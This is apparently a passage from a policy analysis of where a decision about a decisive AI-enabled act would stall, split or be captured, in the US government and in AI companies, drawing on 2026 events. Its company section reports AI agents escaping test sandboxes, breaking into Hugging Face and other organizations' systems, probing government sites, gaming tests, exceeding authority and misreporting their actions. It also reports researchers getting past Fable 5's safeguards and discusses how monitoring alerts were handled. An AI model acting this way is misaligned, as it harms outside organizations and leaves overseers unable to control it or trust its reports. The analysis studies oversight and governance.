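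The rules helped an attacker who concentrated tokens on a few targets, a strategy that would have worked for a human player too. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who sees this can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all four.

One game can't establish how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, although CSIS claims that this one did. Researchers would need to have China specialists and several AI models play Beijing against the same defenses many times, and then compare their choices.

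Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026) describes a US Army game about a war in the Pacific, played with cybersecurity executives from 14 technology companies. After the game, the Army was considering giving AI agents more autonomy, especially in wartime, under a policy that would vary human involvement with the level of risk. Such a policy would settle some approvals in peacetime. This would save time in a crisis, but some people who could otherwise have refused would lose the chance to do so.

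### What two hours around a table leave out

A two-hour exercise can't measure how long an organization would take to decide, because it ends after two hours however hard the question is. Everyone the group needs is already in the room, has heard the same briefing and has nothing else to do. Much of the delay that routines and vetoes could cause comes from people outside the room, such as a lawyer who hasn't seen the file or a treasury team that can't start until another team has finished.

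The exercises are also a poor test of Model III. RAND asked its players to represent their assigned offices without being bound by them. A player who spoke for the treasury had no staff to defend and no budget to lose, so he could easily give way. Groupthink also has little chance to appear, because RAND's facilitator is there to draw out discussion and the president, whose opinion might silence people, is absent.

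Players in a group influence one another, so Smith and colleagues have only four independent results from 50 players. Even if all four groups did the same thing, most such groups might not. If 47 percent of all such groups would do it, all four would still do it about 5 percent of the time.

The lack of real consequences could push players either way. Some may be bolder than they would be in office, while former officials who want to look responsible in front of their peers may be more careful.

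An exercise about a decisive AI-enabled act could put the eight parties of the invented case in separate rooms and simulate each day in two minutes, so that a 180-day lead lasts six hours. Some parties would learn about the model only if others told them, and in half of the runs the president would announce a preference at the start. Observers could record how much of the lead each stage used, whether the parties gave contradictory orders, and who never heard about the decision. The players would still know that no rival was going to retaliate.

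## Where would a decision stall, split or be captured in the US government?

In the US government, a decision about a decisive AI-enabled act would probably stall while agencies assessed the company's claim, and split while they carried out the president's order. A small group could most easily capture the decision at the approval stage. In 2026 the government made several hurried decisions about frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), which are a first test of these predictions.

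The test is weak because officials were deciding who could use commercial models and what rules AI companies should follow, not whether to halt a rival's program. Many details also come from unnamed officials, some of whom may have talked to journalists to win an argument inside the government.

The table gives a prediction for each stage of the invented case. All five are inferences from theories about other kinds of decisions.

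| Stage | Likely failure | Reason | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Capture | The first people to hear can choose whom to tell | Bureaucratic politics |
| Assessment | Stall | Agencies have no routine for checking the claim | Organizational process |
| Options | Stall | Officials who dislike a proposal only have to keep blocking it | Veto players |
| Approval | Capture | The president can give the order alone, and advisers who know his wishes may agree too soon | Veto players and groupthink |
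| Execution | Split | Each agency follows its own routines and protects its own work | Organizational process and bureaucratic politics |

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to put frontier AI on the government's classified networks. The Cipher Brief dates Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Defense Department to July 2025. The two later fell out because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

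On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for less than an hour, according to The Decoder. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* reports that the department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop its restrictions, and that Amodei refused on Thursday evening. On Friday President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies that already relied on it. Within hours, Hegseth told his department to declare Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government forbid contractors to use a company's products. The government had normally used this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

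The department made two designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal judge in California struck down one in August, partly because she found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing. According to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), the government opposed the request on 18 November.

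The California ruling came on 27 August, 181 days after Trump's order. In the invented case, the rival would have caught up the day before. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster, but only if someone who knows about the plan brings a case, so courts are unlikely to be veto players in a secret decision with a short lead.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

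Some accounts describe only half of the event, which makes it easy to mistake for two. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, mentions the ban on foreigners but not the general shutdown. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic imposed one because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (John, 2026).

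John traces the directive to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

The Commerce Department ended the ban in two steps. International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that the department cleared Mythos 5 for selected American organizations on 26 June. On 30 June, eighteen days after the directive, the department lifted the remaining controls on both models.

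A limit in Anthropic's systems turned a ban on some users into a worldwide shutdown. This fits the organizational process model, in which the people who carry out an order decide many of its details. In the hypothetical case, a president might order an attack on one group of data centers and learn that nobody could confine the AI model to them.

### Report: who would hear first?

A company with a decisive capability would have to choose which part of the government to tell. By the middle of 2026, the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department was reviewing its models, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep using one of them. The NSA, which intercepts communications and protects military networks, is part of the Defense Department.

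The choice would affect who took part in the decision. In May a Times reporter asked Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, whether Anthropic could do anything to get back into favor. He answered, "not at the Department of War", the administration's name for his department. A company in that position might well go to Commerce or directly to the White House. Officials there could then decide when the defense secretary heard the news.

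Some agencies have recently withheld information from one another and from Congress. *'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on accounts from eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, describes several cases. The office of the director of national intelligence briefly stopped sending reports to lawmakers and their staff after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Late in 2025 the FBI stopped sharing some intelligence with the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks because FBI leaders thought the center was exceeding its authority.

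These cases show how easily officials can cut each other off from information, but not that anyone captured a decision. Lawmakers stopped receiving reports after the military operations, when the president had already decided. The director's staff had also accused lawmakers of leaking, which would be a legitimate worry if true.

Agencies may also be slow to learn that an AI system has misbehaved. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* relays a WIRED investigation, whose sources said that a contractor's Claude agent ran on an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months and that Accenture should have reported this within 72 hours. Accenture says that an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations, so the case is weak evidence. But the White House evidently sees room for improvement, since a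 new task force will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

The Fable 5 case is evidence against a slow report stage. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, and by 12 June news of the flaw had reached someone with the power to act. But news of a danger may travel faster than news of an opportunity, because officials expect to be blamed for holding back a warning.

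### Assessment: whose estimate would the president get?

The president would need to know whether the model worked and how far behind the rival was. He would normally rely on the intelligence agencies to judge the rival's progress. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, combines the agencies' views in joint assessments. For decades, the CIA was the main author of these assessments.

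The CIA stopped writing these assessments with the council in 2025, during a feud with Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. Reuters traces the feud to her office's decision to revoke the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. Two people told Reuters that the council now produces assessments more slowly, and five said none of them had focused on the war in Iran. But a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully", and an official in the director's office said output was close to its historical level. Gabbard resigned in June and Jay Clayton replaced her in August, but two officials said problems from the feud persisted.

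In the invented case, the president might therefore receive two separate estimates of the rival's progress. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that when coordination breaks down "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". Having two estimates could delay the decision while agencies argued, but it could also speed the decision up, because the president can use the estimate that supports what he wants to do.

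Published estimates of the American lead over China already differ. The Times reported that US experts put it at six months or less. The Cipher Brief cites a lag of three to six months for Chinese open models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek has acknowledged, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap could be larger or smaller, because Chinese companies have unreleased models.

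How much these differences matter depends on how long officials take. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, having told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role. If the period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027. The table compares 120 days with the estimates, counting a month as 30 days.

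| Estimated lead | Share of the lead that 120 days would use | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 133 percent | None |
| 6 months | 67 percent | 60 |
| 7 months | 57 percent | 90 |

A government that took this long over a decisive capability would have little or no time left for approval and execution. But the force has a much broader question to answer, and nobody has told it that a rival is about to catch up. The review of Fable 5 is a closer comparison. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" it. Even a delay as long as the full eighteen-day ban would use only a tenth of a 180-day lead.

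The government has also begun to develop a routine for vetting advanced AI models and their users. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has run voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An October analysis in Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI ask the administration each week to approve new users of their most advanced models. The reviews could make a future assessment faster, because officials would already know whom to call and how to get access. They would help less with the claim in the invented case, because checking that a model is safe to release is different from checking that it could stop a foreign data center.

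Officials would also depend heavily on the company for evidence, a difficulty that officials in the European exercises shared. According to Hindustan Times, the government's AI safety body has an annual budget of $15 million, while Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models is worth $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year. A company that wanted the government to use its model would have a reason to describe the tests favorably.

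Coordination can take time. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a memorandum of 13 October. Part of its job is to stop the department's offices from pursuing conflicting cases. According to National Law Review, prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to give the task force a formal veto, but the lawyers who analyzed it expect the notifications to slow investigations. In the invented case, this might matter if the FBI suspected that a spy had stolen the model. Notifying the task force would make prosecutors less likely to disrupt an intelligence operation by accident, but it would also delay their start.

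### Options: what would the camps around the president offer him?

Trump's advisers disagree about how closely the government should supervise AI companies. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, are among those who have encouraged some oversight. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael at the Defense Department worry that new rules would slow American companies or reduce competition.

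Bessent's position fits the idea that officials' opinions depend on their office. Hindustan Times reports that he is particularly afraid of AI models damaging the financial system. Sacks is harder to explain this way. He ran White House AI policy until he left the administration earlier in 2026, but he still advises the president. His influence seems to come from access to Trump rather than an office, which supports Krasner's criticism of the bureaucratic politics model.

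These camps might divide differently over a decisive act. Bessent might oppose it for fear of economic retaliation, or support it because a Chinese model could threaten American banks. Sacks and Michael want American companies to move fast, but they might not support attacking a rival. The disputes of 2026 are better evidence of how the officials bargain than of what each would recommend.

In May Trump scrapped a draft executive order that would have made companies submit their models for a government safety review, after Sacks and others persuaded him that the 90-day review would give Chinese competitors an advantage. In the invented case, such a review would take up half of the lead. According to Hindustan Times, Bessent and Wiles backed another order over the summer, but opponents of regulation weakened it.

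The arguments continued into the autumn. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported in September that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months about guardrails. On 29 September Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win.

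The voluntary accord that followed months of meetings may have been a refusal of binding rules rather than a stall, because the advisers who opposed such rules got what they wanted and Trump may have agreed with them. The episode does show that opponents of a proposal have the easier task, since existing rules stay in place until someone changes them. In the invented case, opponents might lose this advantage once the rival was about to catch up.

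Military options could also be slow because plans take a long time to write. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Tadross and Jonker, who say that American operational plans "take two years to write" and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. Two years is about four times a 180-day lead. Tadross and Jonker were calling for faster planning with AI, so they had a reason to choose an alarming figure. In a crisis, the president's staff would more likely adapt an existing plan, as the Air Force did in 1962, than write a new one.

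### Approval: how small could the circle be?

On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth took only a few hours to ban Anthropic, a major supplier, from the federal government and label it a security risk. They had argued with the company for days beforehand, but it is not clear from published accounts which other officials they consulted. The speed is consistent with capture, but also with a president who heard from everyone during the week and decided on Friday.

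About two months after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Pentagon had barred itself from using what might be a very powerful cyberweapon, and a former official told the Times that "panic set in". This is weak evidence of poor consultation, because few officials could have known in February how capable Mythos would be. They did know that leaving Anthropic would hurt. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published eleven days before the ban, reported a senior Pentagon official's prediction that the separation would be extremely painful.

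The Super Intelligence Force's membership suggests who might be close to a future decision. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton, Michael, Kupor and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. They report to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, but neither list includes a diplomat.

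Leaving the State Department off a policy task force is not capture, and Trump could call a full meeting of the National Security Council before any use of force. But a president in a hurry might instead consult the task force because it already knows the subject.

Groupthink is a risk even if the right departments attend, because the advisers already know much of what the president thinks. Trump has dismissed concerns about AI as a hoax and wants the United States to stay ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some intelligence analysts avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. They did not say whether this included assessments of AI. If it did, the president's circle could agree on an action without anyone at the meeting suppressing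 a warning, because analysts would never have written one.

There is also evidence against a closed circle. In 2025 Trump stopped sales of an Nvidia chip to China, then allowed them after meeting the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2026 his administration imposed the ban on foreign users and lifted it within three weeks. A president who changes course this often is open to new arguments, or at least to people who manage to meet him. Someone excluded from the first meeting may therefore get a second chance, but the order could also change after the person in charge of execution has begun the work.

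Congress could add a formal check, but probably not in time. Before the midterm elections of 3 November, Hindustan Times suggested that lawmakers might press harder for AI rules if Democrats won both houses. But a new law could easily take longer than 180 days to pass, and rules about commercial models would not necessarily limit a president's power to order an operation abroad.

### Execution: would the agencies do the same thing?

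American agencies can carry out some decisions quickly. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that the State Department and two civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic's products on the day of Trump's order. A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

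The Gemini claim is the most direct challenge to the prediction that organizations take a long time to do new tasks. An unnamed official made it in response to criticism that the Pentagon was slow, and didn't say how many people could use the model after four days. Installing a new version of a supplier's product is also a fairly familiar task. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces need years to turn AI into a real battlefield advantage. Both claims could be true, because installing a model is much easier than changing how thousands of people fight. For a cyber operation that a few specialists could run, four days may be the better guide. Preparing the rest of the armed forces for retaliation would probably take much longer.

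Lizka Vaintrob argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that a government that adopts AI slowly may rush to adopt it in a crisis, with less time for testing and security. Fast execution in the invented case could therefore mean that officials had skipped checks that would have revealed a fault in the model.

Removing Claude took the Pentagon much longer than four days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude. In August officials said they had replaced it on close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used it. But on 11 September some classified work had still not been moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson later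 said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. By then more than seven months had passed since Trump's order, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China.

Meanwhile the military was relying on a product that its leaders had called a security risk. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites sources who said the military used Claude in the strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after Trump's order. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out the contradiction. The commanders were not disobeying anyone, because the leaders' own policy created the inconsistency when Trump allowed six months for the change.

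The orders to contractors are better evidence of a split. In mid-July the Air Force told many large military contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September from the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk their business with the Pentagon. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), summarizing a report by Breaking Defense, attributes the deadline to the Air Force Research Laboratory and says it was earlier than the Pentagon's. Within a month the Air Force told the contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for the moment.

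A Pentagon official described the second message as temporary and insisted that the order to remove Anthropic's products was absolute. Contractors had been told in writing to wait, while the department was telling journalists that nothing had changed. The Air Force may have had a good reason, because it wrote in its message that the guidance could change again with the litigation. Legal caution can split a decision, as well as rivalry between officials.

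The Commerce and Defense Departments also treated Anthropic differently. Commerce cleared the company's Mythos 5 model on 26 June for a restricted group of government departments and companies, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the safeguards. Less than three weeks later, the Air Force was threatening contractors for using Anthropic products. Commerce had asked whether outsiders could misuse the model, while the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's power to restrict how the military used it. Each position made sense for the department that held it, and the bureaucratic politics model explains many contradictory policies in this way.

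Of these cases, the NSA's use of Mythos comes closest to the use of a decisive capability. According to the Times, officials allowed the agency to use versions of the model on an "experimental" basis, despite the Pentagon's ban. The agency tested American military networks for weaknesses and looked for vulnerabilities in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed senior official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". In the invented case, specialists might likewise keep working on the model after their department was told to stop.

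It is less clear whether this was a split or a deliberate exception. The memo of 6 March let the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, grant exemptions for critical work when no alternative existed, and the NSA's work could have qualified. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. His answer, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), does not rule out other uses. A dated exemption signed by Davies would show that the leaders had chosen to make an exception. If the NSA had carried on without permission and obtained it later, the agency would have split from its own department.

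## Where would a decision stall, split or be captured in an AI company?

An AI company would probably lose time before its leaders heard about a decisive AI capability. A few executives could then decide among themselves whether to use it, and the decision would be most likely to split once staff, suppliers and officials had to carry it out. Several urgent decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 give this prediction some support. But most of them were decisions to stop something, which one executive can order, whereas a decisive act needs many people to cooperate.

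### Who can say no?

A chief executive can start most projects without a vote. Companies differ in who can overrule or replace that person.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei | Demis Hassabis, under Alphabet's Sundar Pichai |
| Who can overrule or replace him | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints | The board, most of whose members a special trust has the right to elect | Pichai and Alphabet's board |
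| Investors that also supply computing power | Microsoft, among others | Amazon and Google, among others | None needed, since Google runs its own data centers |

OpenAI has two safety bodies. The company wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, described below, that a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to its leaders. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, oversees this work. Under commitments that OpenAI made to state attorneys general in 2025, the committee has the formal power to halt a model's release, but secretly lending an unreleased model to the government might not count as a release.

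Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company. Its power is over who sits on the board, so it can't directly forbid a particular act. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change its powers. Google DeepMind failed to win more legal autonomy from Google in 2021 and has no independent board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so a handful of people could make the decision there.

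Investors and cloud suppliers have no vote on individual operations, but a supplier could refuse to run one. Under the earlier test for informal vetoes, that refusal would matter if moving the model elsewhere took longer than the company's remaining lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. New shareholders could sue over a reckless act, but only after learning of it.

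Staff have no formal veto either, but when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, the board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. They could make that threat because the dismissal was public. If a decision were secret, only the few people who knew about the model could refuse to work on it. A resignation would hurt the company slowly, unless the person who left told a journalist about the plan or was one of the few who could run the model.

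### Can a company decide quickly and carefully?

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), by the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt, complicates an assumption behind much of the argument so far, that deliberation slows decisions. Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms, whose products and competitors changed very quickly, and interviewed each firm's top managers about a major decision, such as a new product or strategy. The fast firms decided in under four months, while the slow ones usually needed a year or more.

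The fast firms used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. Their managers constantly tracked current figures on sales, cash and production, so they didn't have to start collecting facts when a decision came up. Slow firms relied more on forecasts and formal plans. Fast firms also compared several options at once, while slow ones tended to study one option and look for another only when the first fell through.

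Considering extra options can save time if a firm checks them at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that checking an option takes 30 days and each option has a 40 percent chance of proving workable. A firm that checks one at a time needs 30 / 0.4 = 75 days on average to find one that works. If it checks three at once, each round has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, and the average falls to about 38 days. The firm needs enough staff for three studies at once and, as with the Polaris teams, the options must not all fail for the same reason.

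Fast firms consulted the whole team and still decided quickly. The chief executive usually tested ideas on an experienced adviser first. If the team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the choice. Eisenhardt called this *consensus with qualification*. In veto-player terms, nobody in a fast firm could block a decision indefinitely. Slow firms waited until everyone agreed or a deadline forced them to choose.

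Her study therefore qualifies the claim that deliberation slows decisions. Most of the delay comes from waiting, gathering facts late and considering options one at a time. This fits what the European evidence suggested about voting rules, and it weakens a chief executive's excuse for leaving the board out. But eight firms in one industry are a small sample, and managers who knew how a decision had turned out may have remembered it as more orderly than it was. Even four months is two thirds of a 180-day lead. These firms could also revise most of their choices later.

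Later studies partly agree. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) compared 32 organizations in three industries and found that those that considered more alternatives at once tended to decide faster in all three industries. Faster decisions were associated with better results only in biotechnology, the fast-moving industry. J. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally (2003) surveyed 318 chief executives and found that firms that decided faster later grew and earned more. Those firms tended to centralize strategic decisions, which is less reassuring than the team consultation Eisenhardt described. Leslie Perlow and her colleagues (2002) described an internet start-up caught in a "speed trap", where each fast decision made its managers feel they had to make the next one even faster. None of these studies measured what happens when a company quickly decides to do something it can't undo.

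### The alert of 27 June

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timeline combines OpenAI's account, its later announcements, and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
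| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert sounds, and staff begin stopping the tests less than six hours later |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and then the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
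| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, an upcoming model with possibly critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The response on 19 July was quick. Staff had seen an alert about related behavior on 27 June and let the test continue, although the break-in had not yet happened. An internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access around 26 May. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of those messages.

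Allison's organizational process model fits this well. On-call staff had a routine for security alerts and traced this one to an authorized test, which may have made it look less alarming. OpenAI admits that this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories, and that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But the staff may instead have weighed the risk sensibly on the facts they had. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these explanations, because OpenAI asked its independent reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), which excludes the advice of 27 June.

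The case also shows that decision latency is hard to measure, because OpenAI learned only gradually what its agents were doing. Some staff knew part of the story in May, others learned more in June, and its leaders understood it only in July.

A longer delay affected people outside the company. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model accessed a database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) briefly mentions the incident. OpenAI reported it to Australia on 10 September, 84 days later. If a company took that long to tell its government about a decisive capability, it would use up 47 percent of a 180-day lead. The 84 days include any time before OpenAI's staff noticed the access, so the company may have known about it for much less time.

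### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the two-week training pause: the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI published this on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and outsiders who might have objected, such as investors, heard about the pause only then. OpenAI's 21 July announcement (OpenAI, 2026) had put the Safety and Security Committee in charge of overseeing the review of the incident, but this does not show that the committee ordered the pause.

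OpenAI's posts describe the pauses as something "we" did. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. Neither account shows whether he decided alone, followed the Safety Advisory Group or had to persuade reluctant colleagues. We can't tell from the speed of the decision alone, because the fast firms Eisenhardt studied consulted their whole teams.

Restarting took more work than stopping. OpenAI first blocked a whole class of work in its research systems, then decided case by case what could resume. It held back one large run until 28 August, after the shorter pause had ended. On 7 August it had said Astra might meet its highest threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it did, and in the same post the company judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Those 25 days are 14 percent of a 180-day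 lead, and they suggest how long assessment might take even for a company that already has the model, the testers and a written threshold.

The September pause began within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A condition like this lets leaders take as long as they need, but it also leaves them to argue about how much confidence is enough and gives staff who dislike the pause no fixed test to meet.

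On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model exceeded its authority more than the company would accept and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who called safety and alignment a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain did not say who made the decision.

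OpenAI's decision to shelve the product shortly before its developer conference is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company releases. But lawmakers and journalists were already watching the company closely, so releasing a flawed model could have harmed it more than waiting.

### Anthropic stops on suspicion

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says staff stopped all such tests that day, as soon as they found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. On Friday they identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. They notified the organizations the following Monday and published an account on 30 July.

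Anthropic's staff stopped the tests before they were sure anything had gone wrong, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue in June. This comparison is too favorable to Anthropic, because its staff already knew what had happened to OpenAI. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, so nobody had noticed the problem for about three months. Once staff had a reason to look, they checked 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six.

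The two companies soon disagreed in public about how much to stop. Axios reported that Anthropic said on 14 August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible, because a company can suspend some training environments while it keeps training the model in others. Outsiders can therefore learn little from whether a company says it has "paused".

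Anthropic had stopped work earlier in the year for its own reasons. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had learned to game its tests. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Its security team also had the company move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to product work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

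Those criteria gave staff a clearer condition for ending the interruption than OpenAI's promise to resume when it felt confident. The reassignment also shows that an AI company can quickly move many people to a new task. But some engineers would probably object to attacking a rival's data centers, while few would object on principle to improving security.

Anthropic found a weakness similar to OpenAI's June mistake. In both companies, someone lower in the organization decided that an automated warning could wait. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

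### Why stopping is easier than acting

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the test had continued because staff were unsure. Now the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Suppose each of the three teams would independently recognize a real danger 70 percent of the time, and any one team's doubt is enough to cause a pause. The chance of a pause is then about 97 percent, compared with 34 percent if all three had to agree to stop. This rule also produces more false alarms. If each team wrongly suspected a harmless event 10 percent of the time, 27 percent of harmless events would cause a pause. Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses about 20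 percent as much as the monitored models do.

If any team can stop the work, all of them must agree for it to go ahead, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. The quick pauses of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that a company could carry out a decisive act quickly. They are better evidence that someone inside could halt one, but only if the leaders kept the ordinary rules in force, and an executive who wanted to act might declare the operation exempt from those rules.

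Even an order to stop can be hard to carry out completely, and an order to act would involve far more steps that staff could miss. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family involved had stopped. Six days later they found another version still running and shut it down.

The table applies all this to the five stages. The predictions are inferences, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

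| Stage | Likely failure | Reason | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Stall | Junior staff fit an unfamiliar sign into a familiar routine | The advice of 27 June |
| Assessment | Stall, probably short | Tests take weeks, but the company controls the model | 25 days to confirm Astra's rating |
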